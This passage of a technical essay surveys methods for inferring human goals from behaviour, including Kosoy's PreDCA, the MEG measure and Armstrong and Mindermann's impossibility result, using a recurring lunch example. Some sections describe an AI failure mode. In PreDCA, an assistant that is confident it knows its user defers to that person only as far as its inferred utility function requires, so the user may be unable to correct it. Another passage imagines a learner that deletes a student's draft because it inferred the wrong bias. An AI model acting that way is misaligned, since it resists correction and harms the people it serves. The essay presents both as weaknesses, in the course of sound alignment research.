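The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon on the roundabout route, although 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent because that balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" describes the wall-turning path without any goal. This case is less obvious to a human observer, who might say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals available to the learner.

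On the random path, both mixtures did worse than guessing each of the 100 moves at random, which would take exactly 200 bits. The learner still assigns a 92 per cent probability to the triangle being a device, because the device mixture needed slightly fewer bits than the other mixture. It has no hypothesis for behaviour that is neither a habit nor the pursuit of one of the four goals. A lunch assistant could likewise become confident about the wrong goal if the user's real reason was missing from its list.

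These are six short paths, made for demonstration, and Orseau and colleagues say that a comparison with human judgements remains to be done.

### Changes of goal and systematic mistakes

Earlier research on how people interpret others' movements found that people often switch goals partway through. The fifth path imitates this by having the triangle set out for the magenta balloon and turn towards the green one before getting there. With a single fixed goal, the agent mixture needs 132.9 bits for this path, 40 more than the device mixture, so the learner would have classified the triangle as a device.

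To allow for changes of mind, Orseau and colleagues assume the goal changes at step t with probability 1 ÷ (t + 1). If it never changes, this adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits by step 20. A change adds about the same amount again, plus 2 bits to specify which of the four goals comes next. On the fifth path, allowing changes reduced the total to 43.7 bits. The learner's inference about the new target remained uncertain until the triangle passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

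This prior suits someone who rarely changes goals. Suppose the office worker pursues health from Monday to Thursday and pleasure on Fridays. That takes two switches a week, and by day 20 each switch takes about 5.4 bits to encode, even with only two goals to choose from. A whole week of lunches takes only 5 bits to encode, so switching could never shorten the total. A learner with this prior would need a single goal that includes the Friday exception, or it would have to treat the burgers as mistakes.

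The planner in the grid experiments also models mistakes crudely. It has full information about the grid and goes wrong only at random. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is trying to win, despite having almost no chance, and many of the player's bad moves come from misjudging the position in predictable ways. The planner would probably need a very high noise rate to fit those moves, which would make the goal of winning look like a poor explanation.

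### Goals that almost any behaviour would serve

The goal "have some lunch" is very short and fits every day in the log. If the learner gave a goal full marks whenever the user achieved it, this one would score higher than almost any other. A goal that rewards all outcomes equally would do even better, because no behaviour could lower its score.

The planner used by Orseau and colleagues avoids this by choosing at random among equally good actions. If a goal makes all four moves on the grid equally good, each has a probability of one quarter, so the goal predicts no better than guessing. Encoding 100 moves with it takes at least 200 bits, while a goal that singles out the actual moves needs far fewer.

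Oesterheld gives a more general version, set in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose states change according to fixed rules and in which nothing is labelled as an agent. To infer the preferences of any pattern of cells, Oesterheld imagines that an approximately rational chooser selected the pattern in order to maximise U, and defines the likelihood as the probability of selecting that pattern. For each U, the probabilities of all patterns add up to one, so when many patterns serve U equally well, each has a low probability. This fits our ordinary judgements about entropy. Entropy increases around almost every object, but we don't usually say that the object wants to increase it, because entropy would have increased without the object too.

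The same reasoning applies to lunches. Suppose the imagined chooser makes no mistakes and picks at random among the logs that satisfy a goal. The lengths of the three goals below are again illustrative.

| Goal | Length | Ten-day logs that satisfy it | Cost after 10 days | Cost after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have some lunch | 3 | 1,024 | 13.0 | 23.0 |
| At most one burger a week | 6 | 36 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
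| Follow the Friday rule exactly | 14 | 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

"Have some lunch" falls behind because it allows everything. After two weeks, the goal of eating at most one burger a week is ahead. Someone trying to eat less meat might well have that goal, but it leaves the day of the burger open, so it needs more bits each time the burger falls on a Friday. By the fourth week the last goal leads. It is hardly a goal, since it only restates the user's behaviour as a target and offers no help with falafel. Normalising the likelihood removes goals that are too vague, but then favours goals that are too narrow unless the simplicity prior penalises them enough.

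Oesterheld acknowledges that the proposal is unfinished. Defining the likelihood requires a theory of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute, and Solomonoff's prior makes the calculation incomputable. Trivial objects with trivial preferences might also dominate the result. In Oesterheld's view, only the pattern of cells exists, with no hidden true utility function for the calculation to recover, and the posterior-weighted average of the utility functions is as close as anything can be to the pattern's actual utility.

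### Dividing by luck

Kosoy has put a similar idea into PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a theoretical protocol for an AI that works out who its user is and then pursues that user's utility function. It weights each utility function in proportion to

2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the person, judged by U)

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. Taking −log₂ of the probability gives a quantity g, measured in bits, which is large when a random policy would rarely match the person. The logarithm of the weight is then g − K(U), apart from a constant. Kosoy also uses the difference between g and K(U) as a measure of how much a program behaves like an agent. A table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is now, but the utility function that describes this achievement is so long that the table gets no credit for it.

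This formula ranks the three lunch goals, all of which the user fully achieves, in the same order as the table above if every log is equally likely. It can also score goals that the user achieves only in part, without a separate noise rate. For example, the user partly achieves "as many salads as possible", with 16 salads in 20 days. Someone choosing by coin toss would get at least 16 salads with probability 0.006, so g is 7.4 bits.

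Dividing by Kosoy's probability is closely related to applying Bayes' rule. If all policies are equally likely, the result is proportional to the probability that someone picking at random among all policies at least as good as the observed one would pick that one. These values are not quite likelihoods, because the cutoff for "at least as good" depends on the observed policy. For a utility function that ranks all 1,024 ten-day logs without ties, they add up to about 7.5 instead of one. Finely graded goals therefore get a bonus of up to 2.9 bits over goals that treat all logs alike, which is a small distortion once there is a reasonable amount of data.

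### How PreDCA looks for its user

PreDCA tries to identify the user from the AI's general knowledge of the world, rather than assuming the AI already knows who the user is. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the AI's hypotheses describe both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The AI counts a program as running somewhere in the world if the world would have been different had the program given a different output.

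The AI uses g to pick out the agents among the programs running in the world. It then looks for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. The engineer who switched it on is a precursor, and a cat that could have chewed through the power cable may be one too.

Kosoy suggests identifying the user as the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. The user can see everything the AI displays, so the user's observations should depend very strongly on the AI's actions. A rough neuroscience-based model of humans would help to exclude the cat. Many programs could have produced the user's behaviour, so the AI selects the one with the highest g − K(U) and adopts its utility function. It considers the user only as they were before the AI existed, so it gains no advantage by changing what the user wants.

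The search for precursors also filters out malign hypotheses, such as the simulated universes in Christiano's argument. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel trace this danger to "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the universe the learner's camera is, because someone running a simulation could make these rules much simpler. Their framework gives the learner no privileged position and uses no bridge rules.

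PreDCA also checks directly for hypotheses that place the AI in a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could have prevented the AI from existing, and so should appear among the precursors. The AI therefore discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Kosoy has suggested that this check might be unnecessary, because an AI and a user who observe the same world and start from similar priors should reach compatible beliefs. This depends on a conjectured theorem about agreement between such agents.

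Kosoy lists several weaknesses. The definition of a precursor breaks down if a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer would build the AI, because the engineer not building it is then a contradiction. The classifier that separates humans from other precursors has no concrete design. Once the AI is confident it has found its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. This last weakness looks especially serious, because the user might be unable to correct a mistaken inference.

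The underlying theory also restricts which utility functions an agent can have. Its *monotonicity principle* is roughly that running an additional computation can never make things worse, yet people want some things not to happen. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy takes this apparent conflict more seriously than any other objection. Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

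### "Act exactly as this brain would"

PreDCA would be of little use if the winning utility function merely described the user. A function that scores 1 for acting exactly as this person's brain would and 0 for anything else fits everything the person has ever done. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* rejects searching for the best-fitting utility function for a similar reason, because the best match would model more than it should. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy accepts that every policy is optimal under a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's impossibility theorem relies on this sort of reasoning, but Kosoy argues that behaviour can still reveal a utility function.

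The complexity weighting penalises the copying function, because a brain takes a great many bits to describe. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the distribution from which the random policies in Kosoy's formula are drawn. The formula works with any distribution, and two natural choices give opposite results.

Suppose first that all sequences of actions are equally likely. If the person makes T choices between two options, a random sequence matches all of them with probability 2⁻ᵀ, so g is T bits for the copying function. If describing the brain takes B bits, the total is about T − B, which rises by one bit with every choice. Most real goals gain less than a bit per choice, because people pursue them imperfectly and the goals leave some choices open. The copying function therefore eventually scores higher than these goals, however large B is.

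For a whole brain, "eventually" might be longer than a lifetime. Someone who made ten two-way choices a second for eighty years would make about 25 billion choices, and an exact description of their brain could well be longer than 25 billion bits. But Kosoy's formula compares whole policies, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so T could be far larger than the number of choices anyone makes. The learner can also go wrong without copying the whole brain. In the lunch example, the function that copies the Friday rule overtakes "at most one burger a week" in the fourth week.

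Suppose the random policies come from a simplicity prior, meaning each is the output of a randomly chosen program. If the shortest program for the person's policy has B bits, a random program reproduces that policy with probability at least 2⁻ᴮ. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so g can't exceed B under any utility function. The copying function needs roughly the same B bits, plus a few to turn a policy into a score, so its total is at most about zero. For the function that copies the Friday rule, the total is at most 12 − 14, or −2, even after a thousand weeks.

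A genuine goal can do better if it is much shorter than any policy that achieves it. Winning at go looks like such a goal, but a short program that searches every continuation would also play perfectly. If slow programs count fully, a planner of c bits combined with a goal of K(U) bits does at least as well as the person. That limits g to K(U) + c, so the total for any goal is at most c. A simplicity prior therefore stops the copying function from winning just because there is a lot of data, but it also limits the evidence for real goals. As with the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues, a penalty on running time would help, because exhaustive search would no longer count as an easy way to play go.

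In the lunch log, "always salad" takes 5 bits and satisfies the goal of at most one burger a week as well as the user does. Under a simplicity prior, that goal's g is therefore at most 5 bits and its total is at most −1. Neither this goal nor the copying function gets a positive total, which seems right for such a simple routine. The log is little evidence that the user has a goal rather than a habit. To infer a goal, an assistant would have to observe choices in more varied circumstances.

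Changing the distribution doesn't determine the utility of situations that the policy avoids. One can set the utility to zero after an action that the policy never takes, and the policy will still be optimal. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether a utility function could be altered slightly in this way, far from what the optimal policy does. Kosoy agreed that this made a conjecture in the agenda "obviously false" and proposed ways to repair it. If an assistant has never seen the user near a falafel stand, "salad is good and falafel is worthless" fits the log as well as "salad is good". A simplicity prior favours the version without the extra clause, but this is a guess, because the log contains no evidence about falafel.

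By 2023 Kosoy had renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and still described it as a hypothesised protocol. According to a later note on the agenda, new work has been published and research continues in several directions, but there are more open problems than researchers to work on them.

### Leaving the person's actions out of the goal

Another way to exclude the copying function is to not let utility functions refer to actions, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much a goal, or a set of possible goals, helps to predict what a system does. They don't try to identify which goal the system is pursuing.

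To calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), one first chooses a utility function over outcomes. For each average utility that a policy could reach, one then finds the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents of different ability who want the same thing and are otherwise unpredictable. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the policy that best matches the actual behaviour, minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

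The MEG paper's first example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-matching policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using that policy's predictions, each move takes 0.72 bits on average to encode, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so MEG is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats (the natural-logarithm units used in the paper). A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. In the lunch log, a user who has salad on four days out of five also scores 0.28 bits a day for the goal of eating salad.

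Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, but it does change the results of some standard methods in inverse reinforcement learning. MEG is zero if the behaviour is random or can't affect the outcome. Less intuitively, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they describe a signed version that treats avoidance as negative.

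One test of the score used a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal square along the edge of a cliff, with a wind that sometimes pushes it off course. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. A second test kept the agent optimal but made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. Measured against the true reward, the score fell again, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal.

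By contrast, the score stayed high for the easier tasks when the learner had to search for the utility function itself. The agent always walked to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path very well, even though it was narrower than the agent's real reward. Similarly, if an office worker would enjoy any light lunch but always takes the salad because it is next to the till, a learner looking for the most predictive goal would infer that the worker specifically wants salad.

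Excluding actions works only if the learner can tell them apart from outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues note that, given enough utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. For example, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. In the lunch case, ordering a burger is an action, while being full, spending less and eating less meat are outcomes. Having a burger on the plate could be either, and if the learner counts it as an outcome, it can again mistake the Friday rule for a goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, which is what PreDCA does.

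To compute the score, a learner needs more than a log of behaviour. It must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, or have a good model of what they would lead to. The score can change a lot when circumstances change, and it can be misleadingly low if nobody measured what the system cares about.

They prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate outcome, the behaviour looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. Suppose the user eats salad only to lower their cholesterol, and lunch affects their cholesterol only through what they eat. The log will then provide at least as much evidence for wanting salad as for wanting lower cholesterol. The two goals lead to different lunches only when the connection between them breaks, for example if the canteen starts serving its salads with a dressing that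 is worse for cholesterol than the burger.

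## Can simplicity tell preferences from mistakes?

Simplicity alone can't tell preferences from mistakes. A learner that infers goals usually fixes the planner in advance. If it has to infer the planner too, many combinations of planner and reward function explain the same behaviour, and some of the shortest are absurd. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe this problem in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most replies add an assumption about how people plan, and each assumption could be wrong.

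### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. A reward function R scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1, and a planner p turns those scores into a policy π:

p(R) = π

A pair is *compatible* with a policy if it produces exactly that policy.

They make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that the learner already knows the user's whole policy. In the lunch example, the assistant would know what the user orders on every ordinary day, after a price change, on a public holiday or at a falafel stand that doesn't exist yet. More observation would add nothing, because the assistant could already predict what the user would do in any situation.

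Even then, every possible reward function R is compatible with the policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. For example, the claim that the user loves soup above everything else fits the policy if the planner follows the Friday rule whatever the user wants. A learner with no view about which planners are plausible therefore learns nothing about R from the policy.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every score doesn't change what the person prefers, and watching a faultless chooser in enough different environments can resolve most of the others. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy already specifies what the person would do in them. Economists have a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choice probabilities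 alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor (how much the person values the future relative to the present). A user who orders salad may care a great deal about old age but discount it steeply, care moderately and discount it little, or overestimate salad's health benefits.

The assistant could try to play safe by minimising its worst-case *regret*, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a 2017 theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. For a single lunch, the worst case is a meal that scores −1 when the alternative scores 1, for a regret of 2. The assistant risks this whether it orders the burger or the salad. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1 whichever meal the user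 prefers, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Knowing the user's complete policy doesn't help, since it rules out no reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. To infer preferences from behaviour, a learner needs *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already.

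### Three degenerate explanations of the Friday burger

Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this one does not. They construct three *degenerate* pairs, which reproduce any policy perfectly and give no useful information about what the person wants. For the Friday rule they are:

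- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The user wants nothing, and the planner follows the Friday rule regardless.
- **A greedy planner with a copying reward.** The user gets 1 point for doing what the Friday rule prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate score.
- **The same pair with both parts negated.** The user loses a point for following the Friday rule, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest score.

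The table compares these pairs with one that many people would find reasonable, in which the user prefers salad every day but gives in to temptation on Fridays. The last row negates the reasonable pair. The lengths are again illustrative. The Friday rule takes 12 bits, and turning it into a planner or a reward function takes 2 more. The zero reward takes 1 bit, a planner that picks the highest score takes 3, and each minus sign takes 1. The reasonable pair takes 5 bits to score salad above burgers and 25 for a planner that specifies what tempts the user, how strongly and when.

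| Pair | Length | Weight | What an assistant maximising the reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 15 | 0.76 | Anything |
| Greedy planner, copying reward | 17 | 0.19 | The same as now |
| Both negated | 19 | 0.05 | Burgers from Monday to Thursday, salad on Friday |
| Prefers salad, tempted on Fridays | 30 | 0.00002 | Salad every day |
| Reasonable pair negated | 32 | 0.000006 | A burger every day |

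All five pairs predict the same lunches, so their weights differ only because of their lengths, and a thousand weeks of observations wouldn't change them. In the average of the reward functions, the zero reward adds nothing, the copying reward outweighs its negative, and the result is almost entirely the copying reward. An assistant that maximised this average would order what the user already orders.

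The greedy pair is degenerate because the same construction works for any policy, though in an example this small it can look like a sensible description of someone who enjoys a burger on Fridays. If the user misread the menu and ordered something they were allergic to, that order would count as what they wanted under the copying reward. The last row isn't obviously absurd, since some people love burgers and eat salad out of duty.

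The reasonable pair can also be short for a routine this simple. A crude planner that reverses the user's preference every Friday might take only 10 bits, which would make the pair as short as the shortest in the table. But that planner wouldn't explain why the user gives in, or predict whether chips or falafel would have the same effect.

### What is proved and what is argued

The formal result depends on the reference language. Someone could design a language in which a one-symbol program outputs the reasonable pair and every other pair needs a program millions of bits long. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if certain basic operations add at most c bits to a program's length. These operations include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into a planner that ignores its reward function or into a reward function for copying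 that policy, and negating both the planner and the reward function in a pair.

The proof then starts from the shortest pair compatible with the person's policy. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and wrapping the policy gives a degenerate pair. In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair built this way is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. A similar proposition covers the pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits.

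Two pairs count as comparable if their complexities are within c bits of each other, but their weights can still differ greatly. If c is 10, one pair could have about a thousand times the weight of the other. If negating a pair adds 2 bits, the original has four times the weight of its opposite. The mixture then favours the original, but if these are the only two candidates, the opposite still has a probability of 0.2, and no observation of behaviour will reduce it.

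The propositions also leave open the possibility that the reasonable pair is itself the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that it is not as a conjecture, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would nearly solve the whole problem. They give three arguments for it:

- Human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include such facts with the right numbers.
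- Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and in another, people changed their minds about which answer to a gambling problem was rational. Choosing one set of judgements adds information that isn't in the policy.
- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

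The second argument seems the most important. A reasonable pair determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation, whereas under the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere. A program for the reasonable pair therefore specifies the shortfall in each situation as well as the policy. Unless a short calculation can derive the shortfalls from the policy, this program must be longer than one for a degenerate pair.

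One can accept this and still doubt the conjecture. Human biases are complicated, so the reasonable pair is long, but the shortest program for a person's policy must also be very long. If people act by passing desires through a flawed planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. The learner would still have to identify which part of that program was the desire and which was the flaw.

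The NeurIPS (2018) peer reviews published with the paper discuss the same gap. One reviewer objected that the draft assumed without justification that the map of biases is complex given the policy, and that it put no upper bound on the constant. The reviewer also pointed out that the regret theorem was not new. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer was convinced by their explanation of the assumption and raised the paper's score, but still wanted more emphasis on the result about simplicity. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The later version of the paper states the claim about the reasonable pair as a conjecture.

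Penalising running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner would be slower if it had to score every action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the reward function's source code can detect the copying reward and run the policy just once.

Physics also has theories that no observation can distinguish. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The choice between them hardly matters, because an engineer would build the same satellite under either theory. Preferences are different, because the meal an assistant orders for a user depends on which explanation of the user's behaviour it accepts.

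### Requiring competence and a simple goal

An obvious reply is to require more than a short total length. If the planner must be good at achieving what the reward function scores highly, that excludes the indifferent planner, which ignores the scores, and the negated pairs, whose planners seek out the lowest scores. If the reward function must also be short, one that copies a complicated policy is penalised for its length. Kosoy's measure includes both requirements.

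Limiting only the length of the reward function still allows the indifferent planner, whose reward is as short as possible, and limiting only the length of the planner still allows the greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and reward function to have similar lengths. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows hybrids, such as indifference from Monday to Wednesday and copying on Thursday and Friday.

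Competence is a more promising requirement, and it is the kind of normative assumption they recommend. But it favours interpreting habits as wishes. Someone who smokes every day looks more competent if they want cigarettes than if they want to quit, and the user looks more competent if they want a burger on Fridays than if they give in to a craving for one. The learner has to allow some incompetence to get these cases right, and it can't infer how much from the policy.

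The method also has to determine where to allow for mistakes. A reader commenting on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never taken heroin. One explanation is that they would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. Another is that their mistake is not taking heroin, since after trying it they would behave like someone who wanted it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour and treat the person as competent in most things. Almost everyone would reject the second because of what they already believe about people and drugs.

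### Looking at how the person decides

Observing only what a person does leaves out how they decided. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show what information about the decision process can add. Alice has a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. Only one hand can beat hers, and Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain the call.

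Knowing how Alice decides could distinguish them. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would show whether Alice wanted money or wanted Bob.

This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Brain data could help, because explanations that predict the same actions may predict different neural activity. But a brain doesn't label its variables, so a scientist who recorded all of Alice's neural activity would still need an assumption to decide which pattern was an estimate of winning and which was a desire.

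The same caution applies to a learner's own candidate programs. A variable called "preference" in the best-fitting program may reflect only how a programmer or a language model tends to write code.

### Learning the planner from data

A learner could also try to infer a person's biases from examples. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, then used it to infer rewards. To get around the impossibility result, they had to assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the learner already knows the rewards for some tasks or the person is close to optimal.

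The tests used simulated agents that walked around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

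Averaged over the twelve types, the learned planners earned 85 to 90 per cent of the maximum. The same kind of network earned 67 per cent when it assumed perfect planning and 80 per cent when it assumed random noise, so learning the biases helped. But a neural network is an imprecise planner, and the table shows how this lowered the results for agents that planned perfectly. The ranges cover two training procedures.

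| Learner's planner | Share of maximum reward earned | Actions predicted correctly on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, no biases | 98% | 26% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 87% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal planning | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Learned from scratch | −4% to 3% | 63–72% |

The last row is a practical example of the impossibility result. A network that started without any assumption of competence could predict actions better than all the others, yet the rewards it inferred were worthless. The exact planner did the reverse, inferring the rewards almost perfectly while predicting only a quarter of the actions. (Many squares had several equally good moves, which made exact prediction difficult.)

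Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This holds for agents without noise, where the exact planner earned at least 87 per cent even when the agent was biased. But it does not hold in general, because the exact planner earned less than 10 per cent for some noisy agents. No people took part, and people probably have different biases in different areas of life, which would violate the assumption that they always plan in the same way.

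### Restricting the planner to known biases

Psychologists have already described many biases, so a learner can start from those instead of discovering them. Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overvalue whatever comes soon. In their basic version, an outcome d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

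Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 15 to Alice and a donut is worth 10. She starts four steps from the café, and her route passes a donut shop after three. At the start, the café counts for 15 ÷ 5 = 3 and the donut for 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 10 and the café, one step further on, counts for 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, so she goes in. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change in preference, while a *sophisticated* one does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

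The learner considers a range of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, along with whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. It then applies Bayes' rule to the observed moves. In one test, an agent chose a donut shop in two episodes and took a detour to the vegetarian café in a third. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

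Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent also thought that the agent preferred the café. Both figures are close to one half, so they are weak evidence that the agent really preferred it. But they show that counting choices isn't the only sensible way to infer a preference. The model's probability also depends on the prior, and it rose when the learner initially considered high noise less likely.

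This approach avoids the degenerate pairs because none of the permitted planners ignores the reward function or minimises it. It also assumes that the undiscounted utilities are the real preferences and that discounting is a mistake, which someone who values the present highly might dispute.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply the same strategy to attention. They infer from an agent's actions which objects it fails to notice, and they tested the method on driving scenarios from Waymo's recorded data. The drivers were artificial agents, so the test shows that the method can handle realistic scenes, but not yet that it can identify real drivers' biases.

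Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to finish in two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

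### When the assumed planner is almost right

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order. A planner model is robust to an error if the inferred reward always stays within a chosen distance of the true one.

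The results are mostly negative. If a small change in the reward function changes the predicted policy only slightly, as in the standard models of noisy choice, then no guarantee against small errors in the observed policy is possible. One reason is that a small error in the measured frequency of a choice can reverse the inferred preference. A user who slightly prefers salad might choose it 51 per cent of the time, while one who slightly prefers burgers might choose salad 49 per cent of the time. Confusing the two would matter little to the user, who barely minds which meal they get, but the distance doesn't take account of how much is at stake.

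Errors about how much the user values future rewards are more worrying. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, it can't guarantee that the distance between its inferred reward function and the user's is below 0.5, at which the two have almost nothing to do with each other. Suppose a user values each step at 0.90 of the one before, and their reward function includes a bonus of 900 for entering the canteen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The later penalty counts for 900, so the two cancel and never affect what the user does. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.89, the penalty counts for only 890 and every visit seems to gain 10 points.

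A user with the same reward function but without the bonus and charge would behave identically to this one, so a learner that assumes 0.89 must infer the same reward for both. Yet under that assumption the two users want different things, and increasing the bonus and charge can make the difference arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions lead to outcomes. The amount of noise in the person's choices is an exception, since the standard noisy-choice model tolerates any error in that parameter.

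These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of reward functions might weaken their results, if the true one stays in the set. A simplicity prior could help, because a pointless bonus and charge take extra bits to describe. But it would not remove an error that happened to make the wrong reward function shorter to describe.

People also change as they gain experience, which most planner models ignore. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. If an observer assumes only that this person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can find the preferred action in each situation but nothing else in general. It might learn that the person likes a burger best on Fridays, but not whether soup or salad comes second. Assuming that the person chooses better options with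 higher probability, according to a fixed formula, allows guarantees about the whole reward function. But this requires the person to estimate the value of every option perfectly, which is an odd assumption about someone who is still learning.

### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a learner can use what it knows about some of a person's values to infer others. People want many things because they expect them to lead to something else. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps, she will probably want to be vaccinated. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her, and that she thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccine is then worth 15 to her, apart from any value it has in itself. An ordinary utility function could record the 15 but not the reason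 for it.

The argument is mainly about predicting values a person has never had a chance to reveal. For example, a learner can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and safety. But the same structure could help identify mistakes. If an assistant knew that the user wanted lower cholesterol and believed that burgers raised it, the Friday burger would fit badly with the user's other values, and temptation would become a more plausible explanation.

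However, the learner still needs to start with the direction of at least some values before it can use the structure to infer the rest. An outcome's total value is its own value plus the value of its effects on other outcomes, so reversing the sign of every value leaves all the relations intact. If Miriam wanted flu, she would also want to avoid the vaccine, and her preferences would be just as consistent. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

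### Testing the user instead of watching

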